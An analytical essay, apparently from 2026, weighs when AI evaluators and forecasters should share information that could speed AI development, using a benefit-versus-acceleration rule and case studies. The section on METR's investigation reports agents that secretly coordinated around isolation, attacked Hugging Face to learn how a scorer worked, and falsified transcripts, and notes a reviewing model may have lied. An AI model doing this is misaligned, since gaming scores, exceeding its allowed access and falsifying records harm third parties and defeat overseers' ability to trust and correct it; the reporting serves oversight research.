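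A cooling-off period aimed at commercial use would have to cover a kind of work instead of a single employer, so it would restrict departing staff much more. Banks and hedge funds often handle this with garden leave, where they keep paying someone who has resigned until the waiting period ends. If a tenth of an evaluator's staff left each year and each received a year's salary to wait, the payroll would grow by about a tenth. That is a lot for a non-profit that depends on donations, and most of the money would go to people who did not intend to found an AI company.

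## How much does sharing speed up AI?

Whether a forecaster's commercial use of information should worry anyone depends largely on how much sooner AI capabilities arrive because of it. The earlier comparison, of the benefit with the chance of misuse times the harm, combined this with the separate matter of how bad an earlier arrival would be. Separating them gives a more useful rule. A researcher should share if

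B > p × d × v

- B is the expected safety benefit of the disclosure.
- p is the chance that someone who receives the information uses it commercially.
- d is the number of days of acceleration that the disclosure itself adds if someone does use it.
- v is the harm from each day of acceleration.

B and v need a common unit. If one unit is the harm from one day of acceleration, v is 1, and a disclosure with a B of 2 is worth making even if it brings AI capabilities forward by nearly two days.

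It is easy to overestimate d. Suppose a start-up makes AI progress arrive ten days sooner, and a tenth of its success comes from information its founders heard in confidence. Then d is one day, because the founders would have sped up progress by the other nine days without that information.

Some people reject the assumption that v is positive. In his exchange with Leong, Barnett said that accelerating AI was likely good for the world, which puts v at zero or below. The right-hand side of the rule is then at most zero, so he should make any disclosure that has a benefit, however large d is. Leong conceded that if advanced AI were far enough off, there might be an argument for speeding it up so that it arrived before biotechnology caused a catastrophe. Evidence about d can't settle this disagreement, but it helps people who already think acceleration is harmful and want to know how much of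 it they risk causing.

### Three disclosures

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them for a real disclosure.

| Disclosure | B | p | d | p × d × v, with v = 1 | Result | Deciding term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published trend in the cost of AI | 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | Share | B |
| Private set of 3,000 tasks with graders | 0.05 | 5% | 2 | 0.1 | Withhold | p |
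| Elicitation method told to one researcher | 0.3 | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | Withhold | d |

Anyone can use a published trend, so p is 100% and d has to cover all its readers combined. But developers know their own costs and learn little from an outsider's estimate of them. With these numbers, publishing would still be right even if d were nine times as large. The result depends on whether anybody outside the industry acts on the trend. If officials ignore it, B may fall below 0.1, and then even a small acceleration is too much.

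A forecaster gets little from 3,000 graders that he couldn't get from the scores, so B is small. The d of 2 days comes from market prices. A similar set would cost a developer about $6 million at $2,000 a task, the top of the usual range. Anthropic reportedly discussed a budget of $1 billion a year for RL environments, and a developer spending at that rate would spend $6 million in just over two days. Getting the set free therefore saves the developer about two days if it is short only of training tasks, and less if it is also short of chips. With B and d fixed, sharing is right only if p is below 2.5%, so a use restriction, or knowing the forecaster well, can change the answer. For a set of 40 tasks, d is about 42 minutes.

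For an elicitation method, d is the hard part. Suppose the method is as useful to a developer as 10% more computing power for training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides a way to turn this into days. Using benchmark scores collected by Epoch, it estimates that better algorithms reduce the training computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. (Besiroglu and Erdil had worked on the same quantity before they founded Mechanize.) The gain in days is

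365 × ln(1.1) / ln(6) ≈ 19

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50, at which the method is worth only 9 days. Developers also keep buying more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). If computing power grows at that rate too, the two trends multiply a developer's effective resources by 24 each year, and the method is worth 11 days.

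The 11 days still overstates d, because someone else may find the method anyway. If a rival would have found it two months later, sharing speeds up capabilities that arrive during those two months but barely changes when later ones arrive. For a dangerous capability that is still years away, d is therefore roughly 11 days times the chance that nobody else would have found the method before that capability arrived. If that chance is a little under one in five, d is 2 and the researcher should keep quiet. If it is one in fifty, d is about 0.2, p × d × v is about 0.07, and she should share.

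Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm. In effect, he was guessing the average ratio of B to p × d × v across everything he wanted evaluators to publish. Even if that average is right, the ratio can differ enormously between individual disclosures.

### What the market for RL environments shows

The price in Google's reported deal with Mechanize is a poor guide to d, because it reflects what Google expects to gain, and Google may gain a lot without any capability arriving sooner. When the talks became public, SiliconANGLE noted that Google's coding agents had a reputation for being worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If Mechanize's staff help Google catch up, Google wins customers from its rivals, but the best coding agent may be no better than before.

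The $1.5 billion is also less remarkable compared with developers' spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $1.5 billion would have covered about two weeks of that spending.

Mechanize may have added little, because it had rivals. In March 2026 a New York start-up called Deeptune raised $43 million, nearly five times what Mechanize announced a month later, to build simulated workplaces for accountants, support staff and engineers. Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*, quotes Deeptune's chief executive, Tim Lupo, as saying that it was the first company to build an environment, "a bit over a year ago". If he is right, the business existed before Mechanize launched. But Lupo was promoting his company, and the investor quoted in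 support of it had just led the funding round. Deeptune is also the source of the claims that it has built hundreds of environments for leading laboratories and that these have made agents better at using computers.

Lazarus also gives a market size of $11.6 billion for 2025. That figure comes from the research firm ResearchAndMarkets and covers all reinforcement learning, including tools, so it is a poor measure of what AI laboratories pay for training environments.

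The number of companies already selling environments is better evidence. Barber and Denain found that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly data labelled by people, now sell environments too. Developers also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret, and one founder had seen "substantially more in-housing". According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, to train its ChatGPT agent. With this many suppliers, others would have provided much of what Mechanize sold if Mechanize hadn't.

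It might not have replaced all of it, because good tasks are scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that his company would be earning more if it weren't so hard to make more tasks of the necessary quality, and that nothing else was holding it back. A researcher complained about a "large amount of useless bad environments", such as carelessly built copies of websites. If skilled people are the bottleneck, a new company staffed by them adds tasks that its rivals couldn't easily have supplied. Google's willingness to pay so much to hire particular people fits this explanation.

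Mechanize makes a similar argument in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which calculates what a developer spends on training with one task. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) at $15 per million, and the model makes 64 attempts, one run costs $480. A developer that uses the task five times spends $2,400. Mechanize concludes that buying a worse task to save a few hundred dollars would waste much more than that in computing. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. One forum commenter agreed with the argument's general direction but thought it overstated, perhaps by ten times or more, what developers would soon spend on a typical environment.

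Mechanize's sales pitch and its critics' accusation that it speeds up AI both depend on its tasks being hard to replace. If cheaper tasks are nearly as good, Mechanize is overcharging and is not speeding up AI much.

To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose Mechanize supplies 2% of the industry's useful training tasks, and others would have made 70% of these if it hadn't existed. It then adds 0.6% to the supply. If AI progress rose in proportion to the supply of tasks, this would add about two days of progress a year. Progress also depends on chips, staff and ideas, so the real figure would be lower. Critics who blame people for talking to the founders would then have to estimate how much of those two days came from the conversations. A company can therefore be worth a lot of money even if any single disclosure to its founders speeds up AI by only hours.

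Know-how is the exception, because someone who learns to spot a faulty grader can use the skill on every task he makes afterwards, so its value grows with his output. In a conversation published by Mechanize, one speaker said that laboratories pay more for each test case in an evaluation than for each one in an RL environment. The speaker's reason was that researchers have little time but learn a lot from a few clean examples, whereas training requires huge numbers. A small set of excellent tests could therefore help a developer's staff decide what to work on, even if the developer never trained on it, and the calculation from replacement prices leaves out this benefit.

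### Do public benchmarks speed up research?

Many researchers think public tests have sped up AI a lot. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson credits benchmarks such as ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, with starting the deep learning revolution. He thinks that without them, researchers might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning, because it had a bad reputation and needed a striking result on a test everyone understood.

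Sponsors have also used tests to attract researchers to a subject. NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted the technology, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, hopes to do the same for safety research. It encourages people to write tests of AI models' skills, such as using software that examines a model's inner workings, so that developers have useful goals. It also warns against tests that would mainly lead developers to improve general abilities, such as programming in Python.

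Attempts to measure such effects are less conclusive. *How Small is Big Enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2024) covers 28,393 machine learning papers from 2010 to 2022 that trained models on open labelled datasets. The researchers also interviewed people involved in the field's development and surveyed users of CIFAR-10, a set of images small enough to use on a personal computer. Papers that used CIFAR-10 got more citations from other researchers early on, and still get more from patents. But that may be because good researchers preferred a convenient dataset, and citations don't show that anything happened sooner. The study also received funding from CIFAR, the Canadian research institute whose summer school students labelled the images.

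*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) comes closer to a counterfactual. It used data from before 2012 to predict how many papers large technology companies would have published at top AI conferences without deep learning's breakthrough on ImageNet that year. The actual number began to exceed the prediction soon afterwards, and by 2019 the gap was around 180 papers. This is good evidence that a dramatic public result attracts companies. But the breakthrough combined a high score with a new method running on new hardware, so the study can't separate the benchmark's effect from theirs. Paper counts are also only a rough measure of progress.

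*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a study of shared technology, has similar limits. After Meta released its LLaMA model, researchers who worked on language models increased their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, relative to a control group. But OpenAI released GPT-4 within weeks, which may have contributed, and according to the paper, its data and design don't allow strong claims about cause. LLaMA was also a working model, which gives other developers much more than a test does.

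Most new tests probably have almost no effect, so for an ordinary evaluator's test, d is likely to be close to zero, with a small chance of being large. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that a large share of research used a small number of datasets, while many others never caught on. A test today also has more competitors than ImageNet had, because developers try each new model on hundreds of tests.

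Benchmarks may steer research without speeding it up. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with people who study language processing, who disagreed sharply about what benchmarks had done to their field. Some praised them for getting people to compare methods and exchange ideas. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews work suggesting that benchmarks helped deep learning displace other methods after about 2014, because using a larger model reliably raised scores. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) raises the concern that this may hold back kinds of models that fast progress will need. If so, a popular test could have a negative d in the long run.

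None of these studies measures how much sooner a capability arrived because somebody published a test of it, and no other study seems to. Nor can anyone work it out from the overall trend, where an acceleration of a few days would be undetectable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test a method for detecting sudden acceleration. The method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed.

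An evaluator could run a small experiment. If METR had 20 unpublished tests of similar difficulty, it could publish 10 chosen at random, keep the rest private, and compare how quickly new models improved on each group. This would measure how much publishing a test speeds up progress on the skill it tests, though progress elsewhere might slow as a result.

### When knowing about rivals makes a race safer

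Published results also show developers how far ahead or behind their competitors they are, which may change how careful they are even if no capability arrives sooner. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this effect formally. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published a version by Emery-Xu and colleagues in 2024.

In the model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a research capability x, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes resources away from the race, so a state's performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

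e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance brings victory. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the enmity between the two states. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

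If both states know each other's capabilities, the leader can be careful when the gap between them is large, but both take more risks when it is small. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the race perfectly safe, while a gap of 0.45 leads to disaster half the time and a gap of 0.09 does so 90% of the time.

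If each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states. They know they are probably behind, so they sacrifice safety for speed without knowing whether their rival is too far ahead for this to help.

Whether openness makes the race safer or more dangerous depends mostly on m. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's chances so little that even close rivals stay fairly careful, and openness makes the race safer. When the race is very decisive and enmity is high, openness makes it more dangerous because close rivals discover that they are close. In the paper's main comparison, the switch comes at m = 6.

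Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4, so better information might have prevented the rush. By contrast, when the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans learned that their rival was further along with satellites than they had thought, and they sped up their own programme.

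The model's most important assumption is that capability is fixed, so learning about a rival changes how a state behaves but never makes it better at building the technology. The results therefore apply to sharing test scores and release dates, but not to sharing graders or elicitation methods, which can make the recipient more capable. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's carelessness can also cause one, the race becomes more dangerous because each state benefits less from its own caution.

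In a plain summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively favour openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs. They suggest that m is high when researchers are confident about how to make progress. AI developers are much more confident about this in 2026 than they were a few years ago, so m has probably risen, weakening the case for openness. But nobody has estimated m for AI, and we can't tell whether it is above or below 6.

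The case for openness is clearer in newer models, because competitors in them can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed, and the risk of disaster grows with the gap between the leading firm's capability and a slowly rising level of safety. If the risk is high enough, both firms hold back out of self-interest. But if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result with firms that decide when to stop. The later they learn about each other's progress, the further they push the technology. In Emery-Xu's model, by contrast, each state chooses its level of safety only once, so seeing what a rival is doing can't help either state hold back.

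*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race. Players' position affected how often they chose the unsafe option, while their general attitude to risk did not predict it once position and earlier moves were taken into account. They chose it less often when the risk to themselves was high, but did not avoid it entirely. The results also give some support to the idea that developers who believe they are behind will take more risks, though players in a game have far less to lose than a company does.

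These models also give some reason to doubt the argument that helping Google catch up would be harmless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of a race between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the lagging rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A disclosure that helps a lagging developer catch up may therefore increase the danger even if its d is zero. The rule can allow for this only through B, which should be lower, or even negative, for information that mainly helps a lagging company.

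## What is lost when information is withheld?

The safety benefit of a disclosure, B, depends on what outsiders would know without it. If they would find out next month, withholding the information delays them by a month. If they would never find out, withholding it could leave them badly wrong about something important, or make no difference because nobody would have acted on it.

### What insiders know

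In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders, who write for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimated how much outsiders miss. Buck guessed that an insider's knowledge at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful to him as knowing today everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. He counted only information that helps make AI go well. The AI company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he did not do a proper survey.

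Buck is an unusually well-informed outsider. He talks to researchers at AI companies all the time, and they tell him things that aren't widely known but that their employers wouldn't mind him hearing. Other researchers occasionally let slip something more valuable. The 2.5-month gap he estimates therefore remains even after a lot of informal sharing. Someone who reads only published work is further behind, and Buck would be too if his contacts became guarded, but his estimate doesn't show how much further.

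Insiders' knowledge is also limited. They learn their own company's secrets but have to wait for news of its rivals, and companies keep some projects secret from most of their staff. Buck thinks being a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it, and the quality of DeepSeek's V3 model surprised many employees of American AI companies.

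Buck thinks the most important thing outsiders lack is knowledge of how companies train models to be safe. Companies publish very little about how they do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capabilities. Insiders also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. Buck thinks early news of what unreleased models can do is less important, and secrets about algorithms less important still. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones, and outsiders can learn much about how training works from them.

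### What forecasters and evaluators each need

A forecaster's priorities differ from Buck's because news about capabilities and algorithms bears directly on how fast AI is improving. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Knowing any of this at the time would have helped a forecaster.

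Companies now release models faster because they have more competition. Anthropic began using Mythos internally a month before it published test results for the model, which it did not then plan to release.

A delay of 2.5 months has a limited effect on most forecasts. If some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, a forecaster whose information is 2.5 months old sees a value about 35% below the true one. If he forgets about the delay, he will predict every milestone 2.5 months too late. He can correct for this by extending the trend to the present, and he will then be wrong only if progress has suddenly sped up or slowed down. Such a change could ruin a forecast of next month's test scores. But a delay of 2.5 months hardly matters to a forecast of when AI will be able to do a certain job, if such forecasts are typically wrong by several years.

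Evaluators have a bigger problem than forecasters, because some of the information they need never becomes public. To decide whether to trust a model's chain of thought, an evaluator needs to know whether training pressured the model to write reassuring things there. Tests of the finished model give only indirect evidence of this, and Buck wishes he knew more about it. An evaluator who gets the facts after a model's release is also too late to influence the decision to release it.

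| Information withheld | Loss to a forecaster | Loss to an evaluator | Would outsiders find out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of an unreleased model | Large for near-term forecasts | Large if the release decision is still open | Usually, within months |
| A new training method | Moderate | Moderate | Often, when someone else finds or publishes it |
| How safety training works | Small | Large | Rarely |
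| Records of an AI system's misbehaviour | Moderate | Large | Only if the developer shares them |
| Graders for training tasks | Small | Moderate, because someone has to check them | Rarely |

Buck expects the gap to shrink in the near term but thinks it may grow much larger later. If one company's AI systems speed up its own research and it pulls ahead, it will be under less pressure to release its models, and gossip may stop. By then, more progress will also happen in two months. California already requires developers to report every three months to a state office on risks from models they use internally, but Buck would like to know much more than that.

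### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), described what they found.

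OpenAI planned a two-day visit and provided transcripts of what each agent did and what it wrote while reasoning. At first the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end of their six days they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Their analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

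About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved as intended. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been reading the messages for at least four hours before the attack began took part. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

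Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning and most of their messages. OpenAI published its own report, but without METR the public would have had to take the company's word for much of this. Fuller access also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had thought that a word in the messages referred to a phase of a large project, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

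The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the attack. They also had to ask OpenAI for data rather than search its systems themselves. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded everything after 13 July, although agents got further into OpenAI's own systems after that date. METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to particular training runs where possible, and that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

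More access would not have solved every problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have lied without anyone noticing.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how the research model had been trained. The investigators wrote that, except where the text says so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Evaluators who depend on companies to invite them back also have a reason to soften their criticism. The investigators admitted that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in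 had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

A LessWrong reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident. The reader thought legislators should consider forcing companies to grant this access after serious incidents if they won't do so voluntarily.

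Even with these limits, people learned new things from the report, including people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, described it as a shock and resigned days later with a public warning about the risk of extinction, according to *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed slowing the most advanced AI research. Other events contributed to this, including the attack itself, but it is good evidence that what evaluators learn can affect decisions. The report probably did little to help anyone build a better model, since OpenAI had removed the details about training. In the sharing rule's terms, B was large and d was small.

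### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Access of this kind depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation.

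The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The company opened an investigation. Mint reports that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, and Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

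All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak blame their dismissals on their contacts with evaluators, but their own posts differ slightly. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given him this reason orally, without details, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he called the dismissals "pretextual",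 according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, had opened a sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem was not limited to their work with an evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of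 Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. But he accepted that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons to say little about former staff. A reputation for vague explanations is weak evidence about what happened in this case.

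### The claimed chilling effect

The three researchers also say that the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that OpenAI's communications about the matter had left people afraid to speak. Korbak later said that colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties, and Balesni wrote that they worried the company would search their phones.

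If this is true, outsiders have lost something that no contract with an evaluator can easily replace. But all these accounts come from three people in a dispute with OpenAI, who are repeating what unnamed colleagues told them. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Zvi noticed that current employees had not commented, but they might have kept quiet about a colleague's dismissal anyway.

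The claim is still plausible, because an employee who talks to an evaluator risks her job while other people get most of the benefit. If she can't tell which conversations her employer allows, she will probably avoid some that it does allow. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and clear rules would help whether or not the dismissals were fair. Evaluators could test the claim by recording how often OpenAI employees refuse interview requests and comparing that rate with the rates at other developers.

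*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on models in place until there was independent oversight.

Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off, but it did not. Later in October OpenAI announced that researchers from METR and Redwood had tested its safety systems, and in November it signed its agreements with METR and three other evaluators. But Zvi points out that these evaluators can't read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other, and that OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, which is less than METR had proposed. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses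 only internally. All three dismissed researchers objected that such terms let OpenAI hide what it wants. The terms reduce what outsiders can learn, but they are not evidence that OpenAI's employees are afraid, because OpenAI could have chosen them simply to protect its secrets.

### How much are forecasts worth?

METR's report shows how much an evaluator can do with access. It is harder to show that forecasters make good use of what people tell them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects predictions from experts and from superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), and its record on AI is mixed. Its chief executive says that both groups have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and that their accuracy has been underwhelming. The exceptions include studies of how much AI helps people with a task.

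Anyone could look up most of the benchmark scores and see how quickly they were rising, so some of the forecasters' error probably came from doubting that the trend would continue. Insiders can't correct that doubt by sharing an unpublished score, but more information would have helped with any errors that came from not knowing what developers knew.

Some people doubt that the forecasts change any decisions. In a forum debate about whether forecasting deserves its funding, one critic complained that people say a forecast informed some policy without showing whether the effect was good or bad, and FRI's chief executive agreed. FRI says it has informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior American national security officials, but that confidentiality prevents it from publishing most of the details. It shows them to its funders, who judge for themselves, but outsiders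 are missing much of the evidence on whether forecasting is useful.

In an FRI tournament, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on these benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later offered grants for better benchmarks. It told FRI that the tournament had contributed to this decision, and cited the tournament in the public announcement. This is decent evidence that the forecast influenced a funder's spending, but there is no sign that the forecasters needed confidential information.

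Some disagreements are also too large for private information to settle. FRI asked two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median answers were 32% and 1%. The two groups disagree about how the world will respond to AI over many decades, which no developer has private information about. Inside information might still change people's views somewhat. Buck knows some AI company employees whose views on the risk changed moderately after they learned how their companies train models, though others told him it made little difference.

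No one appears to have published a test of whether private information improves forecasts about AI. Researchers could give a confidential briefing to a random half of a group of forecasters, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the two halves' Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

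Suppose the forecasters without the briefing give a 60% chance that a model will reach a certain score by December, and those with it give 85%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Without the briefing (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| With the briefing (85%) | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The briefing improves the average score only if such events happen more than 72.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. If developers are too optimistic about their own models, the briefing could make forecasts worse.

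AI forecasters would make it cheaper to test how withholding confidential documents affects forecasts, because a researcher could run the same system on the same questions with and without the documents. FRI's benchmark of AI forecasting suggested that such systems might match the best human forecasters within about a year if the trend continued. FRI has also heard that decision-makers particularly want to upload confidential documents to these systems. Using AI forecasters would also make later commercial use of the documents less likely, since the person who reads the forecast would not have to read them.

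### Who bears the loss

Developers usually lose least when someone withholds information about their models, because they already have most of it. Suppose an evaluator has ten findings about a model. The developer already knows eight, a rival developer knows five and an outside forecaster knows two. If the evaluator shares none of them, the developer misses two findings, the rival five and the forecaster eight. The five the rival misses are most likely to matter for acceleration, so a researcher who worries about acceleration should ask what a rival could learn from the forecaster, as well as what the forecaster would gain.

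If insiders stop publishing, outsiders with few contacts at AI companies lose most, while Buck can still ask his friends. If insiders stop talking privately, Buck loses information directly, and so do his readers. If they become guarded only with forecasters they consider too relaxed about AI, they also risk creating the intellectual bubble that the Epoch employee warned about.

Evaluators can't easily make up for lost access with money. CNBC reports that by August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff and can use the money for hiring and computing power, but it can't buy incident records that a developer refuses to share.

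Other companies also need those records. Hugging Face was not testing OpenAI's agents and had no say in how OpenAI kept them apart. A company in its position can defend itself better if it knows that hundreds of agents may work together and why they might attack it.

Withholding information can also hurt developers, because outsiders who are told less will alert them to fewer of their own mistakes. OpenAI's report on the attack, for example, drew partly on METR's investigation, which had found gaps in the data that OpenAI first supplied.

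## Do rules and promises hold when money is involved?

Written conditions help only if people keep them. One sceptic in the argument over Mechanize thought that nobody can restrict how they use what they know. A person who has learned why graders fail can't unlearn it, but a duty can still limit what she does. For example, a former evaluator can refrain from selling training tasks for a year, and other people can see whether she does. If the sceptic is right, people should keep promises about visible acts much more reliably than promises about what happens in someone's head or inside a company.

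### OpenAI's secret funding of FrontierMath

Epoch lost three researchers to Mechanize, but it had itself earlier taken money from an AI developer to build a mathematics benchmark and told almost nobody about the funding.

Nat Friedman, who later invested in Mechanize, paid for a pilot of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

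More than 60 mathematicians contributed. To prevent leaks, Epoch had contractors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems or type them into online editors. Many of them did not know that an AI company was paying or that it would receive their problems and solutions.

Before Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it asked OpenAI for permission to name the company. OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it presented its o3 model. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored a little over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. From that day, Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the answers.

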